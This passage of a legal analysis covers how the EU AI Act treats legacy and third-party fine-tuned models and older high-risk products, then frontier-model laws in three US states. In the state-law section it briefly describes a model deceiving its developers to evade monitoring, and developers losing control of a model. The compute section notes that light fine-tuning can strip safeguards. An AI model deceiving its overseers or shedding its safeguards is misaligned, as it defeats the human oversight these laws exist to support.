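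This reasoning doesn't fit the guidelines well. Systemic risk determines which duties apply to a model, not whether it is a separate model, and the Commission asks about significant differences only when someone other than the provider made the change. The Lab has a stronger complaint that readers can't tell which models a summary covers. According to the news article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI has not disclosed the models' parameter counts, architecture or training methods, so outsiders can't check whether they share a pre-training run. Sol costs $30 per million output tokens and Luna $6, which suggests that Sol is the larger model. Developers more often make small models from large ones than the reverse, so Luna would be an unusual base for Sol.

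Another explanation, which would fit the lifecycle rule better, is that OpenAI developed Sol and Terra from GPT-5.5 and gave Luna its own pre-training run. Only Luna would then have needed a new summary, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle. This is speculation, since OpenAI doesn't name Sol or Terra in the GPT-5.5 document. Sol and Terra could also be separate models that share a summary with another model, but the European Commission allows that only if the contents would be identical, and the provider has to name every model covered.

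Other companies divide their models differently. The AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and that these often show important differences between the models, such as when they reached the market. Google publishes one document for a whole family, even where the Lab sees significant differences in how it trained the models.

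A publisher who wants to know whether OpenAI trained Sol on its articles therefore can't be sure which summary, if any, applies. The AI Office can find out by requesting each model's technical documentation. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is already investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries.

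## Deciding whether a fine-tuned version made by someone else is covered

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model usually takes on no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission treats an outsider as the provider of a modified model only if the change is very large. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close. The question still comes up often because modified models are common. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), thought there were probably at least thousands in the EU.

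The hardest case is a legacy model that an outsider heavily fine-tunes after the cutoff date of 2 August 2025. Under the lifecycle rule, the original provider could do the same training and keep the 2027 deadline, but an outsider probably couldn't.

### The one-third test

The AI Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. The European Commission based its answer on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. For AI models, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few modifiers can easily measure these, so the Commission uses compute as an indicator.

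The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a software company fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of medical text, the same formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9, or 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the original training compute. The company would need to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

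A modifier that trains the whole model only has to compare token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 5 trillion. Each pass over the same data counts separately.

Under the Commission's assumptions for an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, the medical fine-tuning takes about 27 chip-hours, while reaching the threshold takes about 135,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $54 and reaching the threshold costs about $270,000.

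The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would apply equally to models of different sizes. Training on a given amount of new text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a large model would reach a fixed limit after much lighter changes.

### When the original figure is unknown

If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The table shows how many tokens of further training would reach each threshold for three models originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

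| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | Tokens to reach one third | Tokens to reach the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | about 700 billion |
| 100 billion parameters | 9 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | about 56 billion |
| 400 billion parameters (systemic-risk) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5 trillion | about 1.4 trillion |

The fixed threshold is stricter in all three cases, and by the widest margin for the 100-billion-parameter model, which is just too small to count as a systemic-risk model. A modifier who can't estimate that model's training compute reaches the threshold with one-ninetieth as much compute as one who can. Fine-tuning on 56 billion tokens is a big job, but a well-funded startup could do it. It is therefore worth looking for a reported token count or asking the developer, especially since a rough estimate is enough.

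### Repeated changes, and training on another model's outputs

The Commission doesn't say whether several smaller modifications should be counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act uses cumulative compute to classify systemic-risk models. Under that approach, a company that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 1.5 trillion tokens every quarter would cross the threshold in the fourth quarter. Adding up one company's changes makes sense, because otherwise it could stay under the threshold by splitting any project into small enough parts.

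The one-third threshold is harder to apply when strangers modify a model in turn. Suppose one person fine-tunes a model using 20% of its original training compute and publishes the result, and someone else downloads that version and adds another 20%. Together they have added 40% of the original compute, but neither has added more than a third.

If a company uses distillation to train a new model from scratch on the outputs of someone else's model, the one-third test probably doesn't apply, because the company hasn't changed the other model's weights. The company is the provider of the new model. If it instead starts with another company's open-weight model, it makes sense to base the test on the compute used to train that model, not the model that produced the outputs.

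### Duties above and below the threshold

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own work. In the example, that means the 5 trillion new tokens and how it trained on them, not the original 15 trillion. The European Commission also limits the copyright policy and the public training summary to the new data. A modifier outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases the modified model without charge under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

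This limit helps the modifier much less if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. Those duties concern how the whole model behaves, so the modifier couldn't sensibly evaluate only the part it changed. It can argue that its version no longer matches the most advanced models, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

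The rules also seem to leave a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose an outsider adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the 100-billion-parameter model. That is only 22% of the original compute, but it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts towards the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the Commission tells anyone who builds on existing weights to include the compute used to train them. The model would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk, even though the outsider isn't a provider under the one-third indicator. The Commission could reasonably call this a significant change in systemic risk, but it doesn't discuss the case.

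When a modification falls below the threshold, it isn't obvious who is responsible for it. Orrick reads the Commission's approach as implying that the original provider is, even though it didn't make the change. The firm suggests that providers use contracts to require customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. A provider of open weights can't easily do this, because it often doesn't know who has modified its model, and too many licence conditions could disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

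Orrick's reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a provider, because the original company neither developed the fine-tuned version nor released it under its own name. The more natural reading is that the company remains responsible for the original model and nobody has a duty to document the small change. Orrick recognises the drawback that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks that no one has to describe.

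The firm also suggests that a modifier could become the provider by releasing its version under its own name or trademark. If the European Commission's test is right, a new name can't be enough by itself, because people usually rename their fine-tuned models and almost anyone who published one commercially would become a provider. The Commission's Q&A on the guidelines says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

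### A legacy model that someone else changed after the cutoff

The deadline for a version fine-tuned by someone else depends on the size of the change and the release date. The table assumes that the original is a legacy model.

| Outsider's change | Released before 2 August 2025 | Released since then |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute or less | No provider duties | No provider duties |
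| More than a third | Comply by 2 August 2027 | Probably comply from release |

Only the last cell is in dispute. Simmons & Simmons argued that every derivative of a legacy model should inherit its status, regardless of when it is released or how much it has changed. The firm published this on 1 July 2025, seventeen days before the Commission issued its guidelines. At that time, a retailer that had fine-tuned a chatbot couldn't be sure whether the rules covered it. Several of the firm's arguments are much weaker now.

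The firm argued, on grounds of legal certainty, that it would be "farcical" for a minor tweak to bring duties when the original model had none yet. It added that any line between minor and major changes risked being arbitrary. The Commission has now set the line at one third, far above minor tweaks. That number is arbitrary, but a modifier can usually calculate whether it has crossed it.

Simmons & Simmons also feared that the rules would overburden small companies and discourage innovation. This objection is weak for a company that can afford to train on 5 trillion extra tokens and has to document only that training. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the duties of general-purpose model providers as manageable. The objection is somewhat stronger for very small models. If a model was trained with just over 10^23 FLOP, a third of that compute costs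 less than $40,000 at the same assumed chip price, which a small company might well spend.

The argument about documentation is stronger. The firm pointed out that a modifier can't meaningfully explain changes to a model's architecture if no regulatory documentation describes the original. For an ordinary model, the modifier can still list its new data and describe its own training, so the result is incomplete but not useless. The problem is more serious if the original is a legacy systemic-risk model, because the modifier must assess the risks of the entire model, possibly without the original developer's safety tests or any account of the training data. It can run its own tests, but they are expensive.

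Finally, Simmons & Simmons warned that people could sue modifiers from August 2025 while the original provider was still protected. The guidelines don't bind courts, so this risk remains, and a claimant could argue that a modification well below the one-third threshold had significantly changed the model. But any cutoff date leaves some companies open to claims while others have more time, so this is a weak reason for derivatives to inherit legacy status.

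In August 2025, after the guidelines were published, Clifford Chance concluded that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes a legacy model from 2 August 2025 onwards, but only for the modified model. It expected questions about how this would work in practice. It also noticed that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a "new model". The label could matter because a modified version that counts as the same model would have been on the market before the cutoff.

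The wording of the guidelines supports Clifford Chance's reading, because the European Commission ties the grace period to the model's lifecycle, which doesn't include retraining by an outsider.

The European Commission's later answers don't settle the point directly. In an FAQ, it says the 2027 deadline may still apply to a "release" happening now, but it is discussing versions that the same provider developed from the same pre-training run. Its answer about outside modifiers repeats the one-third test and doesn't mention legacy models. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) restated the 2027 deadline without discussing derivatives. It gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, which could suggest a newer version, but the rules it describes match the July 2025 text.

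The best argument for inheritance depends on the final guidelines, so Simmons & Simmons couldn't have made it. In 2026, the original provider can train its legacy model on another 5 trillion tokens and wait until August 2027 to document them, but an outsider that does the same training has to comply at release. The Commission argues that the original provider can't foresee an outsider's effect on systemic risk. That is a good reason to make the outsider responsible, but it doesn't explain why the outsider should get less time, and it doesn't apply to models without systemic risk.

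Full inheritance would also have a drawback, because it would make the cutoff date even easier to avoid. Anyone could take an open-weight model from 2024, give it more new training than it originally had, and release it without having to document it until August 2027. The original provider can already do this, and full inheritance would let everyone else do it too. Under the current guidelines, a modifier who crosses the threshold should comply from release and treat the 2027 deadline as a fallback argument.

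### Is compute the right measure?

The amount of compute used to modify a model does not reliably show how much the model changed. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but chose it because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present, but more as modifiers use more compute.

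Compute is a reasonably good test of whether the duties on training data should apply to a modification, but a much worse guide to risk. A modification that uses a lot of compute has usually used a lot of data, which a copyright owner would want to know about.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring behaviour instead of compute. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission (2025) says the collection that includes this study informed the guidelines, although the Commission kept compute as its indicator.

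They consider two ways to compare a modified model with the original. One gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and checks how often they choose the same answers. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the score, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both models get 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would agree about 65% of the time. If these two agree on 90% of the questions, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71.

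The other method, which they prefer, compares capability profiles. Testers estimate how difficult a task each model can handle in four broad cognitive areas, then add up the differences between the models. With invented numbers, a model that goes from levels 3, 4, 2 and 5 to levels 4, 4, 2 and 4 has changed by 2. If someone else then raises the first level from 4 to 5, the total change from the original is 3, the sum of the two changes. This would help with chains of small modifications, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

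The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model might answer many questions differently but be just as capable overall. Or it might improve a great deal on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks. However, a profile can miss a model that has become better at only a few things, which is a serious weakness if those things are dangerous.

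They also explain why the amount of compute is a poor guide without more evidence. Removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them, so the same compute can have very different effects depending on the modifier's goal. The training method also matters, because some techniques adjust only a small set of added weights and use less compute for a given change. Quantisation can change a model's behaviour with almost no compute. Merging two models also takes very little, so an outsider can do it and stay far below the one-third threshold, however different the result is. Conversely, a company could cross the threshold by training a model on 5 trillion tokens that closely resemble the model's original data, and end up with much the same model.

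This matters most for safeguards. A developer's safety training affects what a model tends to do more than what it can do, and a fairly small amount of further training can weaken those safeguards. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave that to future work. Neither the one-third test nor their preferred measure would reliably detect a model that had lost only its safeguards.

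The study doesn't offer a number to replace one third. The researchers treat that as a policy choice and say regulators would first need experiments on the most common kinds of modification. To study quantisation, for example, testers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how far each profile moved, and check whether the number of bits predicted the change. If it did, regulators could use the number of bits instead of testing every model. Without such substitutes, the researchers expect behavioural testing to be moderately burdensome. For someone who spent $54 on fine-tuning, testing could easily cost more than the modification.

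A better measure wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of it to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves unclear who the provider is after a modification and whether some modified models are regulated at all.

The Commission has some room to act on small but dangerous changes, because its underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk and one third is only an indicator. In its Q&A, however, it describes the exceptional circumstances "specifically" as using more than a third of the original compute. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with a hundredth of that could cite this answer to argue that they never became a provider.

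## Checking products and services built on an older model

A product can be much newer than the model inside it. A company launching a hiring tool in 2027 might build it on an open-weight model from 2024, because that model is cheap to run and the company has already tested it. EU law treats the model and the tool separately. The model has its own provider and its own deadline, August 2027 for a legacy model. The tool is an AI system, which means the whole finished product, including the model, the company's instructions to it and the software around it. How the law treats the tool depends on the purpose the company sells it for and when the tool itself first reached the EU.

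A hiring tool launched in 2028 therefore doesn't become exempt by using a 2024 model. A tool launched before the cutoff can be exempt even if its model is new.

### Is the product high-risk?

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before sale, each system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does this check itself.

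The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under other EU safety law, as many medical devices do. AI systems in machinery can still be high-risk on this ground, but under the July 2026 amendment most of the Act's duties don't apply to them directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

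Classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant marketed as suitable for everything counts as high-risk if uses such as hiring are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't prevent this classification if the marketing promotes them.

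Customers can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that licenses a general chatbot and has it rank job applicants, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If the company did this in 2028, the chatbot's age probably wouldn't exempt it from the high-risk rules, because the hiring system wasn't on the market before the cutoff. The outcome is less clear if HR staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs and still rank the candidates themselves.

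### Which older systems stay outside

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 111 set the rules for older high-risk systems.

| System | On the EU market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
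| Components of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes customers. An employer that uses an exempt hiring tool therefore avoids the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems.

The first two dates need some interpretation. The amended paragraph 2 sets the cutoff at "the date of application of Chapter III", but one part of that chapter has applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes the cutoff for listed uses to be 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin. That is the sensible reading, because the aim is to deal with systems that were on the market before those duties applied.

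Systems for public authorities get a grace period instead of an exemption. It originally ran from August 2026 to August 2030. The amendment delayed the start but kept the end date, which leaves two years and eight months for listed uses and two years for regulated products. A vendor that sells the same hiring tool to supermarkets and city councils will probably have to make it comply by August 2030, unless it maintains a separate version for private customers.

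The large databases include the Schengen Information System and the Visa Information System, which police and border authorities use. The cutoff for their components is still 2 August 2027, four months before the new date for listed uses. It is unclear how the Act treats a component delivered between the two dates. If paragraph 2 covers it, the component must comply by August 2030, which is earlier than the deadline for components delivered before the cutoff.

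### One early sale can cover later ones

EU product law normally goes by the date each individual unit reached the market. Under that approach, a scanner delivered in 2029 would count as new even if the factory had sold identical ones since 2027.

The European Union took the opposite approach in recital 39 of the amendment. If at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the cutoff, the provider may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without extra duties or certification. "Model" here means a product model, as with cars. The EU calls this a "grace period", but it has no end date for private-sector systems.

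For software, the first unit is presumably the first customer's copy or account. A vendor with one customer in November 2027 could sign up a thousand more in 2029, and the exemption would cover them all. The vendor should keep the first contract and a record of exactly what it supplied.

Recitals help courts interpret an article but aren't binding rules, and Article 111(2) doesn't mention types. The recital is also slightly inconsistent, since it requires the design to remain "unchanged" but then says only a "significant change" ends the exemption. The article uses "significant", so a bug fix shouldn't end it.

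### What counts as a significant change?

The Act defines a "substantial modification" but not a significant change in design, and recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. Orrick also describes the exemption as ending when someone substantially modifies the system. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples.

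This definition works badly for older systems. The provider of a new system can list future updates in its conformity assessment, and those updates won't count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. But an exempt system came onto the market before the Act required an assessment, so it usually has no list of planned updates. It is also odd to ask whether a change affected compliance with requirements that the system never had to meet.

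The Commission's Blue Guide suggests a more workable test, which is whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk beyond what was foreseen in the original risk assessment. A provider could prepare by writing a risk assessment and an update plan before the cutoff. Article 111 gives such documents no special status, but they would at least show the original design.

CERRE discusses several changes to a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs, but does not settle most of the borderline cases. The likely results for an exempt tool are as follows.

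| Change | Is the tool still exempt? |
|---|---|
| Bug fix or security patch | Yes, if it doesn't affect how the tool ranks people |
| New scoring weights, chosen in the vendor's settings menu | Probably, because the design already allows it |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Probably, unless results shift between groups of applicants |
| Use for all jobs at the company | Doubtful, because this may alter the purpose |
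| Replacement of the base model | Probably not |
| Use for internal promotions, plus analysis of video recordings | Almost certainly not |

If the customer makes a change that ends the exemption, the customer becomes the provider of the modified system. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then help, including by supplying technical documentation, which it may never have written because its tool was exempt.

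A test based on design can also miss changes that spread from one system to another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update to the first system can make the second less accurate, even though nobody has changed the second. If the second system is exempt, it presumably stays exempt because its own design is the same.

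### A CV-screening tool that replaces its model

Suppose a vendor launches a CV-screening tool on 15 November 2027, built on an open-weight model from 2024. The tool is high-risk because it filters job applicants, but it is exempt because it came out seventeen days before the cutoff. In May 2028, the vendor replaces the model with a newer one.

CERRE considers a similar case, in which the new model significantly affects the tool's accuracy. It says the answer depends on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated the update, or whether the exception for systems that keep learning after sale applies. Neither is likely to help this vendor, because it has no conformity assessment and installing a different model isn't the same as a system adapting by itself.

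The vendor could still argue that the model is a replaceable part and that the tool does the same job as before. The Blue Guide allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. To test this, the vendor could run both versions on the same 1,000 past applications and compare the 100 people each shortlists. The replacement looks like maintenance if 97 names match, but that is hard to argue if only 60 match or if the number of women on the shortlist drops from 48 to 35. These numbers are illustrative, as the Act sets no threshold.

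Vendors usually replace a model to get noticeably better results, so this vendor will probably lose the exemption. The modified tool would then count as a new high-risk system with no further grace period and need a conformity assessment before release. If the vendor had replaced the model in November 2027, the tool would have stayed exempt, because only changes made on or after 2 December 2027 count.

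The vendor would also need a written agreement with the new model's supplier, covering the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A vendor that only downloaded the weights may have trouble finding anyone to sign the agreement.

The vendor could instead keep offering the old version of its hiring tool, which remains exempt, and release the new one only after assessing it. This is easy if the tool runs on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model can retire or update it. The lifecycle rule treats an updated model as the same model, but the update may change the hiring tool's behavior so much that the tool loses its own exemption. A vendor that relies on a closed model should try to secure long-term access to a fixed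 version.

### Does the exemption let in too many systems?

Critics object that the postponement and the exemption together will keep more systems outside the Act for good. According to the website humanxai (2026), they argue that companies now have an incentive to deploy before December 2027, and that a hiring tool launched by then could remain outside the Act indefinitely.

The dates support this objection. For listed uses, the amendment gave companies another sixteen months to launch exempt systems. The change was larger for regulated products. Their duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the exemption covered only systems on the market before August 2026. The amendment postponed the duties by one year and the exemption cutoff by two.

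In the amendment's recitals, the European Union justifies the postponement by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It says keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

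That is a good reason to give companies more time, but a weak reason to permanently exempt systems launched during that time. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 cutoff and given systems launched after it until December 2027 to comply. A better argument for the exemption is that rebuilding a finished product can be expensive, and customers who bought it lawfully need to know they can keep using it. This argument is less convincing for a tool launched in November 2027, more than three years after the Act became law.

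How much the exemption matters depends on how often vendors change their products. Tools built on language models may lose it fairly soon, because vendors often want a better model. A simple scoring system that nobody updates could keep it for decades. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to improve their tools, since switching to a model that treats applicants more fairly could trigger the full set of high-risk duties. Laws against discrimination in hiring apply whether or not a tool is exempt.

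### Older products under other EU rules

The duty to mark AI-generated content has a much simpler transition, a four-month grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. An image generator launched in 2023 must now mark its output even if nobody has changed the generator since.

The marking duty may seem to conflict with the high-risk exemption. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Read literally, that would also exempt the CV-screening tool from marking any feedback letters it writes to applicants. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because the tool would have had to mark the letters at launch in November 2027 but could have stopped a few weeks later.

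The Act's bans have no exemption for older systems. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies had about four months to prepare after the amendment came into force on 27 July.

The new bans cover apps made for these purposes. They also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The provider of an older generator can therefore keep it on the market by adding safeguards, such as filters on requests and images. If people get around these safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, although what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, for example as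 open source.

The bans cover use as well as supply. A business that installed a nudification app in 2024 can no longer use it to make such images. The Act's rules for users don't cover purely personal activity, but criminal law may.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier ones stay permanently under the 1985 rules. The directive makes manufacturers compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective products, and it expressly includes software. Product law normally goes by the date each unit was supplied, so a robot lawnmower first supplied in 2027 should come under the new rules even if the same design, with the same vision model, went on sale in 2025. The directive wouldn't help a rejected job applicant much, because neither discrimination nor lost income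 is enough by itself for a claim.

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 don't have to meet most of these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. But the reporting duties cover older products too, according to the transition clause as reproduced by Springflod, a Swedish consultancy.

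Those duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker of an AI security camera sold since 2023 therefore doesn't have to redesign it, but must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

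## Checking US state laws, and South Korea and China

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the largest AI models. None has a grandfather clause or a cutoff date for models, so whether a duty covers an older model depends on what triggers that duty. Some duties apply to the company at all times and therefore cover models it released years ago. Another applies only when the company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so it doesn't cover a model from 2025 unless the company substantially modifies it.

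The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 but replaced the text before it took effect. The governor signed the new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

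### Which developers the three laws cover

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach it, so the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is far below it.

A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but each state's main penalty clause applies only to large ones.

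A company can become a large frontier developer because its revenue grows, even if its models don't change. Suppose a startup trains a frontier model in 2025 and earns $300 million that year and $700 million in 2026. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, and its new duties in California cover the 2025 model from that day. Illinois gives newly large developers a grace period of at least 90 days, but only for its audit duty.

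California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois covers anyone who "trains" one. A company that finished its only frontier model in 2025 could argue that it no longer trains one and is therefore outside the Illinois act. The argument looks weak because Illinois also requires large frontier developers to file a statement if they merely operate a frontier model, which would be odd if companies that had stopped training were exempt.

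### Duties that also cover older models

The most demanding of these duties is the safety framework. A large frontier developer must publish a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, with no exception for those already released. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

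How much this changes for an older model depends largely on what the company writes in its framework. California's law lists ten topics the framework must address, but doesn't require new tests on models already in use. A company could probably write that it reassesses a released model only after modifying it. If it promises to retest every model annually, it has to retest the 2025 model too, and breaking that promise can cost up to $1 million per violation.

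None of the three states gives older models extra time to comply with the framework duty. This matters less because, as California's legislators noted, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published by the Washington think tank AEI, John Bailey argues more broadly that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

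Frontier developers also have a more concrete duty to report incidents. They must report, for example, if someone steals a model's weights and a person is hurt as a result, or if they lose control of a model and someone dies. They must also report if a model deceives them to get around monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

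These reports cover any of the developer's frontier models, including retired ones. If a company stopped offering a model in 2026 but kept the weights, and someone later stole them and used them to injure a person, the company would have to report the incident.

The same duty can apply to open weights. All three states count harm from a catastrophic risk as an incident, and that risk can come from the developer's own deployment of the model, which includes making it available for others to copy. So if someone used a downloaded copy of a 2025 model in a mass-casualty attack, the developer would probably have to report it after finding out, though the developer doesn't have to monitor the copies. If the attacker had fine-tuned the model first, it is less clear that the incident would concern one of the developer's own models.

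New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing one and paying its share of the regulator's costs. A company that released its last model in 2025 and still runs it therefore has to file. The statement is easy to prepare because it covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and doesn't require test results or training data. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

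| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
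| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the day of deployment | By the day of deployment | By the day of deployment |

The last row is the only duty in the table that depends on deploying something new.

### What counts as a new or substantially modified model?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or while deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card, the technical description developers often publish at release, is enough if it contains all this information.

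In its original form, a model first deployed in May 2025 never needs a report, even if a million new customers sign up in 2027. The duty applies to deploying a *new* frontier model, and a model that has been on sale for two years isn't new in any ordinary sense. That is true even if "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so that each new customer counts as another deployment.

California's reporting requirement depends on when outsiders first get the model, not when the company finished training it. If a company trained a model in 2025, used it internally and first sold access in February 2026, California required a report in February. Lending the model to outside testers beforehand doesn't count as deploying it. But in the EU, some internal use can count as putting a model on the market.

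None of the three legislatures defines "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Companies could choose different thresholds, such as a measured rise in dangerous capabilities or a 50% increase in training compute. A company could publish fewer reports by setting a high threshold.

That freedom has some limits. The company has to follow its own test, and it may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. In New York, the new office that supervises the law can adopt rules to implement it, which could presumably include a definition. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they must report on substantial modifications without a written test for recognising them.

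### How later training counts towards the threshold

The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and adds 3 × 10^25 in 2027. The total for the updated version is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model and needs a transparency report at release. The 2025 version remains below the threshold.

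In the EU, treating an update as part of an older model can give the provider more time to comply. These three states offer no such benefit, and adding the old compute to the new can only bring a model under the law.

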